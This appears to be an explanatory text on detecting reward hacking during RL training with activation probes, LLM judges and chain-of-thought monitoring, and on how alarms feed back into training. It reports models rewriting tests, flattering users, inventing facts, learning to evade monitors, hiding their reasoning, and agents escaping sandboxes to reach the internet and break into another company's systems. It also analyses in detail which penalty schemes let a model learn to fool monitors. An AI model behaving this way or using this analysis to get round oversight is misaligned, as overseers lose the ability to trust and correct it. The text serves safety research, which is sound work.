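The term "reward hacking" is too broad for two people to apply in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into four classes by what the model exploits. The model can exploit surface features that tend to score well, such as length or flattery. It can take a shortcut, such as guessing an answer and inventing a derivation for it. It can exploit weaknesses in the judge that scores it, or it can tamper with its environment, for instance by rewriting the tests.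 For N+1's programming tasks, the engineers might start with tampering and count an attempt as cheating if it changes a test file that the task didn't require it to change.

Next they decide what the monitor will read. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that monitoring can cover hardware, inputs, internal computations and outputs, but has substantial limitations. In a training run, the main candidates are N+1's outputs and actions, its written reasoning, and its activations. Actions show what happened, but often not whether a bad result was deliberate. Written reasoning may reveal that, if the model writes any, while activations exist for every token, whatever the text says.

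The most useful examples are honest attempts that look like cheating. If every example that touches a test file is a cheating one, the probe may learn to flag test files. If N writes its cheating examples in a different style from its honest ones, the probe may learn to flag that style instead. N+1's activations may also differ between reading cheating examples written by N and cheating itself, so it is better to have N label attempts that N+1 made.

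### From activation vectors to a score

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of $d$ numbers for every token. A probe takes these vectors from one layer, often near the middle, and turns them into a single score. With $x_j$ for the vector at token $j$ of a transcript with $n$ tokens, a linear probe computes

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+b)}}$$

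The vector $w$ has one weight for each of the $d$ numbers, so the weighted sum $w^\top x_j$ gives each token a score. The probe averages the token scores, adds a constant $b$, and maps the result to a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring $p$ close to 1 on cheating attempts and close to 0 on honest ones.

An even simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation on cheating attempts minus the average on honest ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that these difference-in-means probes detect reward hacking easily. Its methods for reducing reward hacking also worked on natural-language tasks, although the directions came from coding environments, which is encouraging for a laboratory whose labelled examples are mostly code.

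Averaging token scores works badly for long transcripts because the harmless tokens can outweigh an incriminating one. Suppose every harmless token scores −1 and a single incriminating token scores 8. The average is −0.1 in a transcript of 10 tokens, −0.91 in one of 100, and almost −1 in one of 100,000, where it is practically the same as for a harmless transcript.

An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens deserve attention. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, first pass each activation through a small network to get a shorter vector $y_j$, then compute

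$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,\big(v_h^\top y_j\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}}$$

Each of the $H$ heads has two learned vectors. The value vector $v_h$ gives each token its score, as $w$ did in the linear probe, and the query vector $q_h$ determines how much that score counts. Suppose there is one head, and $q^\top y_j$ is 4 for the incriminating token and 0 for the others. The incriminating token has a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, and every other token has a weight of 1. In the 10-token transcript the score rises from −0.1 to 6.7, and in the 100-token transcript it is 2.2. With 100,000 tokens, the harmless ones outweigh it again and the score falls to about −1.

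Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids the dilution, but a long transcript gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues prefer a design that slides a ten-token window along the text, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest average. In the invented example, the result is 6.7 however long the transcript is.

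These networks are tiny compared with the language models they monitor, which have billions of parameters. If the activations have 4,000 numbers (an invented figure), a linear probe has 4,001 parameters, and a ten-head attention probe with the layer sizes Kramár and colleagues used would have about 412,000.

### How a probe compares with a language-model judge

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, but a similar method can be used to watch a training run. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a closely related attention probe in RL runs.

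The probe's training set had only 3,175 examples after subsampling, all of them short prompts. The test set added kinds of input that were not in the training set, including prompts of up to a million tokens, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as parts of a story. Security experts also supplied harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked.

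Kramár and colleagues compared monitors by a weighted average of their error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and ordinary users would tolerate few interruptions. The table gives some of the error rates, and its last column gives the weighted average over the whole test set.

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
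|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

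The linear probe missed almost every long attack, as one would expect from averaging. Changing the architecture solved most of that problem without any long training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that training a plain attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

The sliding-window probe scored close to the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Whether it ranks above or below them depends on how missed attacks and false alarms are weighted. In an earlier version of the comparison, which gave a missed attack only a fifth as much weight, the same probe beat all three language models. A laboratory should therefore decide how serious each kind of error is for it before looking at the results.

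The best arrangement used both kinds of monitor. The probe classified the clear cases, and prompts with scores in the middle range went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it used Flash on fewer than one prompt in ten. The error bars are wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain.

### Setting the threshold and testing on new behaviour

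Engineers often set the threshold by fixing the false positive rate. If they have 2,000 honest attempts that were not used in training and will accept a rate of 5%, they score all 2,000 and put the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. Wong and colleagues set their probes' thresholds at a 5% false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on a validation set, and drew the test set from different sources to avoid tuning the threshold to it.

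For the last step, the laboratory could train the probe on three of Wang and colleagues' four classes of behaviour, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each class. The results would give a rough idea of how well the probe will detect a kind of cheating nobody has thought of. The probe could still do worse in the run itself. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training when its alarms lowered the model's reward.

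### Reading internal features

A probe's weights are hard to interpret because each number in an activation vector usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to rewrite activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to concepts people can recognise, so an engineer is more likely to find out what set off an alarm.

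Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor on such features. For the activation $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, it computes

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\Big(w_\ell^\top\, \text{PCA}_\ell\big(\text{Std}_\ell(\text{SAE}_\ell(h_t^{(\ell)}))\big) + b_\ell\Big)$$

SAE is the sparse autoencoder, Std puts its features on a common scale, and PCA compresses them to the directions in which they vary most. A linear classifier then uses $\sigma$, the same squeezing function as before, to produce a probability. The monitor averages the probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

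To get training data for the monitor, Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then gave both copies the same prompts. They tested the monitor on copies fine-tuned on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, and treated GPT-4o's labels for the answers as correct. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of reward hacking it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was between 0.76 and 0.95.

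The mixtures were new to the monitor, but the hacks came from the same dataset as its training examples, so this is a fairly mild test of generalisation. The labels are also a concern, because they trained the monitor to tell which copy had produced an activation, and that isn't quite the same as telling whether a particular answer cheats.

Wilhelm and colleagues also found that when the models reasoned in writing, the signal was strongest early on in Llama and towards the end in Qwen. A monitor that stopped reading early to save time would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen.

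### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Another language model can read this text and judge whether the model is cheating, without access to its activations. Later work often cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which, according to Wong and colleagues, showed that penalising a model when a monitor flags its reasoning can obscure the reasoning without stopping the behaviour.

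In July 2025, around forty researchers published a position paper describing the opportunity to read models' reasoning as new and fragile, according to TNW (2026). The evidence at that point was mostly good. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models scored highly on both. The researchers say this measures default behaviour and doesn't test models that are trying to evade a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

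By September 2026 the results were worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its new flagship model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues designed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the monitor, so an earlier AI was watching a later one. In one kind of test, the experimenters plant a hint and the monitor must work out whether it changed the answer. In another, the monitor must identify the steps a model took to solve a problem. In a third, it must predict a property of the output, such as whether the model hacked the reward.

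A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes this mostly to Astra's shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of which are nearly or completely empty. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only the actions to read. A monitor given everything generally did worse on Astra too.

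A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, but in one of the tests behind this improvement, Astra broke the rules just as GPT-5.6 Sol did and simply hid it less well.

OpenAI also measured how well models can change their reasoning when told to, since a model that can do this could make its reasoning misleading. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives success rates of 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to.

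These results measure what Astra can do when instructed, so they don't show how it usually behaves. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and judged it more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. But models still seem to be getting better at evading this kind of monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

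Nobody has fully explained the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation without producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and says it is still looking for the cause.

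OpenAI names activation monitoring as one possible replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. A model that writes no reasoning still produces activations, so a probe always has input. But training the probe requires labeled examples, and if labelers rely on a model's reasoning to determine what it intended, less informative reasoning will also make the labels worse.

### When most alarms are false

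Suppose N+1 produces 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad. A probe catches 90% of the bad ones at a false positive rate of 5%. It raises 900 true alarms, and 5% of the 999,000 harmless transcripts add 49,950 false ones. With $\pi$ for the share of transcripts that are bad, $r$ for the share of those that the probe catches and $f$ for its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

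$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.04995} \approx 1.8\%$$

A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 1,700 hours to find the 900 real cases. For half the alarms to be real, the probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the engineers would have to run the probe on more than 3,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

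Adding a second monitor is usually easier. Suppose a language-model judge reads only the transcripts that the probe flagged, catches 90% of the bad ones, and has a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the probe's, 810 true alarms and about 500 false ones remain, so 62% of the alarms are real, and checking them all takes about 44 hours. If the two monitors tend to make mistakes on the same transcripts, the result will be worse.

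The judge has to read only 50,850 transcripts, about 5% of the total. If it read every transcript without the probe, it would catch 900 bad ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. Adding the probe means catching 90 fewer bad transcripts, but it cuts both the reading and the false alarms to about a twentieth.

A probe can reveal a trend even if most of its individual alarms are false. Suppose N+1 makes 10,000 attempts a day. While cheating is negligible, the probe raises about 500 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 22. If cheating spreads to 1% of attempts, the expected number of alarms rises to 585, which chance would rarely produce. The engineers would know that something had changed before they knew which attempts were responsible. They would have to read a sample to find out whether N+1 was cheating more or its honest attempts were just triggering the probe more often.

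### Small monitors against large ones

The clearest advantage of a small monitor is its low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic and can cover every token of every attempt. Kramár and colleagues point out that a language-model monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the running cost. OpenAI still uses language models to watch all of Astra's tool use, including during its training runs, and describes the cost of extending this to outside customers as significant.

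A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use one, and neither can an auditor who sees only transcripts. Each probe also works for only one model, whereas a language-model judge can read text from any model. The engineers can reuse N's labelled transcripts for a successor to N+1, but they have to record new activations and train a new probe. During a long run they may have to do this several times, because training changes what the activations mean.

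A judge is also easier to redirect when engineers learn of a new kind of cheating, because they can describe it in the judge's instructions, whereas a probe needs examples. In the Gemini tests, Flash missed about half as many disguised attacks as the sliding-window probe, which suggests that a general model handles unfamiliar inputs better. But Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so a language model won't necessarily do so.

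On the other hand, the small monitor is much easier to study. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times from different random starting points, which would be out of the question for a large model. For a linear probe, an engineer can calculate exactly how much each token contributed to an alarm. She can even prove things about it. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $t$ is the value that $w^\top\bar{x} + b$ must exceed to raise an alarm, then no change to $\bar{x}$ smaller than

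$$\frac{w^\top \bar{x} + b - t}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

can silence the alarm, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$.

A proof checker could confirm this, but only as a theorem about vectors. To prove that the probe catches cheating, somebody would have to specify which activations N+1 produces when it cheats, and the engineers are training a probe because nobody can write that down. They have to trust that the labels are correct, that the test cases resemble the run, and that N+1's activations still mean what they meant when the engineers recorded the examples. They can check the first two by sampling. To check the third, they have to keep finding and labelling new cases of cheating during the run, including cases the probe missed.

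## Deciding what an alarm does to the training run

N+1 makes far too many attempts for the engineers to consider each alarm separately, so they have to decide in advance what an alarm does. They can log it and let training continue, stop the run, drop the flagged attempt from the training data, lower its reward, or repair the task that made cheating possible and train on it again. If their choice leaves missed cheating with more reward than caught cheating, N+1 may learn to cheat in ways the monitor is less likely to catch, which researchers call *monitor evasion*.

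### What each response teaches the model

In a common form of RL, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose N+1 makes four attempts at a programming problem. A program earns 0.5 if it runs and another 3 if it passes the tests. One attempt solves the problem honestly, two cheat by replacing the tests, and one fails. The probe catches one of the two that cheat. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group's average, without the rescaling that real training systems add.

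| Response to the alarm | Honest solution | Flagged hack | Missed hack | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| Drop the flagged attempt | +1 | not used | +1 | −2 |
| Lower its reward by 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Repair the task | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

With logging, the two hacks get the same treatment, so N+1 can learn nothing about the monitor. But training reinforces both of them.

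The penalty discourages the flagged hack, but training still rewards the missed one, and the two differ in reward only because of the monitor's verdict. N+1 therefore learns about what the monitor catches as well as about cheating. Dropping the flagged attempt from training reveals less about the monitor, because training still rewards the missed hack but doesn't discourage the flagged one. If the engineers repair the task so that N+1 can't replace the tests, both hacks fail and training discourages them equally, whether or not the monitor flagged them.

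Stopping the run ends the learning. If the engineers then keep restarting with different settings until the alarms go away, they may still select a model whose cheating the monitor misses. But a handful of restarts gives the model far less information about the monitor than a reward on each of a million attempts.

### Penalties in three hackable tasks

Wong and colleagues tested several of these responses in their November 2026 study. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments where it starts to cheat without any prompting or special preparation:

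- In the coding environment, the model solves programming problems for the rewards in the example above, and it can cheat by replacing the tests.
- In the medical environment, it answers patients who suggest a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. It earns 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, so it can cheat by flattering the patient.
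- In the biography environment, it writes a paragraph about a famous person. The scoring counts detail twice as heavily as correctness, and the model cheats by inventing facts.

They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data. In the coding environment, a run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers at some point, or if the model's answers became useless.

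One monitor was a probe trained on data from other tasks. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the particular loophole. Both thresholds were set for a 5% false positive rate on validation data, but on outputs from the coding environment, the probe flagged 9.6% of honest answers and caught only 51% of the hacks.

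Responding to an alarm with a penalty equal to the full reward for a correct answer mostly failed in the coding environment. Most runs ended in hacking, whether the monitor was the judge or the probe. The model solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than it had before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe. It did much better when it trained on a version of the environment without the loophole.

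In these runs, the model learned to lower the accuracy of both kinds of monitor. Four judges had performed about equally well on the validation data, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

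### Why random errors are better than systematic ones

To separate the effect of accuracy from that of evasion, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that started with the correct verdict on each attempt and flipped it at random in a fixed share of cases. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

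A model can't exploit a monitor's random errors. If every hack has the same 90% chance of raising an alarm, the model can't reduce the expected penalty by changing how it hacks, only by stopping. A real monitor's errors follow patterns, so some hacks are less likely to raise an alarm than others.

Wong and colleagues compare what the two strategies earn against the 90% accurate artificial monitor. A successful hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it. An honest attempt always earns 0.5, succeeds about 35% of the time around the point when hacking takes off, and loses 3 in the 10% of cases where the monitor is wrong:

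$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honesty pays better here. More generally, with accuracy $a$ and a success rate of $p$ for honest attempts, honesty pays better if

$$0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a) > 3.5 - 3a, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad a > 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

At $p = 0.35$, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time. The 70% monitor isn't accurate enough, because a hack is worth 1.4 against it and an honest attempt is worth 0.65. Such a monitor could match the real ones mainly because the real ones performed badly.

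The same calculation suggests that the probe's failure didn't depend entirely on evasion. At the probe's starting detection rate of 51%, a hack was already worth about 1.97 and an honest attempt about 1.26. Even before the model learned anything new about the probe, it could gain from the hacks the probe had always missed.

The formula also gives a reason to expect less cheating on easier problems, because the accuracy a monitor needs falls as $p$ rises. It is 90% if the model solves a fifth of the problems honestly and about 75% if it solves half. Wong and colleagues compared a hard set of problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, with an easy set, of which it solved 49%. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also started 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs hardly changed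 the results, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some of the hacking instead of just delaying it. The model eventually has to learn from hard problems, but a laboratory can introduce them gradually.

### How hard to push

Wong and colleagues measured how much of the reward came from the monitor. For the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged, they averaged

$$\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

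where $r_{\text{monitor}}$ is the penalty, $r_{\text{format}}$ the reward for code that runs, and $r_{\text{correct}}$ the reward for passing the tests. They raised or lowered this share by changing the size of the penalty, the alarm threshold, and the form of the response. A penalty proportional to the monitor's score gives the strongest signal, a fixed penalty above a threshold gives a weaker one, and dropping flagged attempts gives the weakest.

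Setups with a larger share had fewer hacking runs (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking at all. A larger share also went with more evasion of the probes, but this correlation was much weaker (0.24). At the extreme, with a proportional penalty weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that the monitor didn't flag.

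Dropping the attempts that the probe flagged avoided one of these problems by preventing the trained model from shifting the probe's scores. The model could still be rewarded for hacks that the probe had missed from the start. When the judge flagged the attempts, dropping them had no advantage over penalizing them.

Dropping attempts can also fail when the monitor is perfect. When Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to drop every true hack, four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted an attempt as a hack only if the model replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Attempts that replaced the tests but still solved the problem stayed in the data and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing test replacement. An engineer who drops attempts should therefore define the forbidden behaviour broadly enough to include harmless instances of it.

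A probe can get worse at detecting hacks during a run that shows no hacking and few alarms. In one run, the penalty came from a probe with a low threshold, and the model never hacked. By the end, the probe raised almost no alarms. But when Wong and colleagues tested it on recorded hacks from other runs, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half the hacks if the model had started cheating later. A laboratory can detect this decline by keeping a set of labelled hacks out of training and running the current model and probe on it at every checkpoint.

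### The improved designs

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the alarm thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and dropped attempts flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with using no monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
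|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 percentage points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 percentage points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 percentage points |

Both improved medical designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the probe lowered performance by only 1.2 points. In the biography environment the judge succeeded, but the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in training, compared with 68% in its test.

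The low thresholds make sense for filtering training data because dropping an honest attempt wastes only the computation that went into it. The improved medical probe caught 75% of the flattering answers in its test but also flagged 48% of the honest ones, which would make it useless if a person had to read every alarm. A laboratory that uses one probe both to alert people and to filter training data should therefore probably set a separate threshold for each use.

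These results come from a single model with 4 billion parameters, which Wong and colleagues trained without a chain of thought. They knew each loophole in advance and could label every hack, which no laboratory can do in a real run, and they warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. The judges also had a large advantage, because Qwen3 235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the model it watched. Model N would be watching a model more capable than itself, so the success of the improved judges may not carry over. The failures are more worrying, since even a small model learned to evade a much larger judge.

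*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a more favourable result for penalties. Its experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to hack from examples during fine-tuning. Three interventions during RL all kept hacking below 20%, but only the penalty preserved the model's performance on the real task. These interventions had some access to the true reward or to whether an attempt was really a hack, so they are closer to Wong and colleagues' artificial monitors than to a probe or a judge. The two studies suggest that penalties work well when detection is reliable, and that most of the difficulty is keeping it reliable under training.

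### Keeping some monitors out of training

Developers can protect a monitor by never letting its verdicts affect the reward. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI recommended against strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, after penalties for incriminating reasoning led a model to hide its intent. The training guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 include a similar rule that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under the guidelines, developers should still tune the graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments.

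OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of misalignment monitoring meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. When one of these monitors flags a training sample, the sample keeps its reward and stays in training, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Training therefore doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish. This approach corresponds to the first row of the table of four attempts.

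Keeping a monitor out of training also makes the absence of an alarm better evidence that an attempt is honest. Suppose a monitor raises no alarm on 95% of honest attempts and 10% of hacks. The absence of an alarm is then 9.5 times as likely on an honest attempt as on a hack. If training against the monitor increases the share of hacks it misses to 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence of honesty. This difference matters for a company like OpenAI, which lists monitoring during training among its ways of measuring alignment in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

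Enforcing the separation has proved difficult. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several released models during part of their RL training. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of the attempts it trained on. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of RL episodes for three of its models, as the safety organisation Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

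Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that its evidence removed about 80% of the concern about the accident. The remaining worry is that training could suppress rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in only 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the graders marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its score on a general test of monitorability. The reviewer thought this was plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

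Redwood Research also points out that hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. Training on a model's outputs alone can change its reasoning, and a later model that learns from those outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Wong and colleagues found a similar limit for judges. In three of the runs where Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges also fell, by 30% to 34%, although none of them was used in the training. So a held-out monitor that resembles the one in training offers only partial protection. A different kind of monitor may do better, since in the coding runs the scores of probes that read layers far from the penalised one did not fall in the same way.

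### Alarms that stop the run

The main objection to keeping monitors out of training is that an alarm nobody acts on prevents nothing. If developers only log the alarms, N+1 will cheat more often and the log will simply record it. A held-out monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its alarms in some way other than training N+1 on them.

OpenAI has people and automatic systems act on the run as a whole. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Under the rule it adopted for serious alerts, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute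 it covers.

This rule makes inaction the exception, which is sensible when the possible harm is a break-in at another company. But a false alarm halts the work until it is resolved, so engineers under pressure to finish a run may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold. A fixed limit on the number of misses would counter that temptation, but it requires an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses. OpenAI has a partial method for estimating this. NDTV Profit reports that the company sends a random 5% of the activity its probes clear to a language-model reviewer. Activity from frontier RL runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

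In September 2026, a model in a live training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier RL training while it strengthened containment. It also ran the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the live case because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in the incident.

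Stopping a run works best for rare and serious events like these. It would be impractical for ordinary reward hacking, which can occur thousands of times a day, and resuming the same run on the same tasks would bring the cheating back. Stopping a run also takes time, during which the model can act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore relies heavily on sandboxing during training and recommends training frontier models without live internet access.

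### Repairing the tasks and training again

Engineers can also use an alarm to find a flaw in a task. If N+1 got a high score by replacing the tests, they can move the tests somewhere N+1 can't write to. This removes the reward for every version of that hack, including the ones no monitor would have detected.

Wong and colleagues' results support this approach, although they didn't present it as one of their interventions. They compared their monitored models with one trained in the same environment without the loophole, which is what a successful repair would produce. In the biography environment, about 49% of that model's factual claims were correct, compared with 32% for the model trained with the best monitor and 11% for the one trained with no monitor. Wong and colleagues also say that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully.

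Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation has proposed testing the idea at full scale. Researchers would take the RL tasks used for earlier models, repair or remove every one that a model had learned to exploit, and train a new model on the cleaned set to see whether reward hacking disappears. If the new model still cheated when given a flawed task, the habit would have to come from something other than tasks that rewarded it, such as the text it learned from before RL.

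There is some small-scale evidence that cleaning the training data helps. Tan's model stopped gaining from weak specifications once he removed the underspecified exercises. In *Countdown-Code*, deleting all the hacking examples from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout the RL run that followed. The paper recommends filtering the data in advance when someone can check it once, and otherwise using a penalty during training.

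A monitor that raises mostly false alarms can still find the flawed tasks, because cheating concentrates on them. Suppose N+1 attempts each task 64 times, and the probe catches 90% of hacks but also flags 5% of honest attempts. A sound task produces about 3 alarms, while a flawed task where N+1 cheats on half its attempts produces about 30. The engineers, or N, can start with the tasks that have the most alarms. Some of these will be sound, for example because they legitimately require changes to a test file, but reading one task takes much less time than reading 64 attempts.

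Repairing the task doesn't undo what N+1 has already learned from it. To undo that, the engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the flawed task affected training, so they need a record of which tasks were in use at each point. They then retrain from there, check whether the cheating has gone, and repeat if it hasn't. Each round can cost a large fraction of what the original run cost. They can save money by first trying a repair on a smaller model or in a short run, though a small model may miss a loophole that N+1 would find.

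Some flaws are also hard to repair. In the medical environment, the flaw is a scoring rule that imitates a biased judge, and a laboratory using such a judge may not have a better one. Even a repaired programming task may have a second loophole that N+1 finds only when exploiting the first is no longer rewarded.

N could write many of the repairs, and the engineers don't have to rely entirely on its judgement, because they can run the recorded attempts through the repaired task. Every known hack should now fail, and every honest solution should still pass. This test won't reveal a new loophole that N introduced, by accident or on purpose, so a different model or a person also needs to try to cheat on the repaired task before N+1 trains on it.

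## Using a large model to oversee a larger one

The engineers can easily see whether another model has succeeded in cheating on a repaired task, but most of N+1's work is harder to judge. If N+1 rewrites part of the payment system and sends a colleague a long explanation, somebody has to check whether the code is right and the explanation honest. People have time to do this for only a small sample. The laboratory could give the rest to N, which understands code and ordinary language but is less capable than N+1.

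*Scalable oversight* covers methods by which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system. Each method depends on some reason to think that judging the system's work is easier than doing it.

### Why a weaker judge might be enough

The simplest method is transcript review, in which N reads a record of what N+1 did. OpenAI already uses language models to review its frontier training runs this way. A weaker reviewer can be good enough when the misconduct is plain from the record. For example, N can recognise an attempt to reach a forbidden server even if it could not do the task N+1 was working on.

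In automated auditing, N also creates the situations in which it judges N+1. It might give N+1 an invoice with an error that would embarrass the company, then read what N+1 reports. N can choose cases with a known honest response, which makes N+1's behaviour easier to judge. However, N+1 may behave better than usual if it recognises the test.

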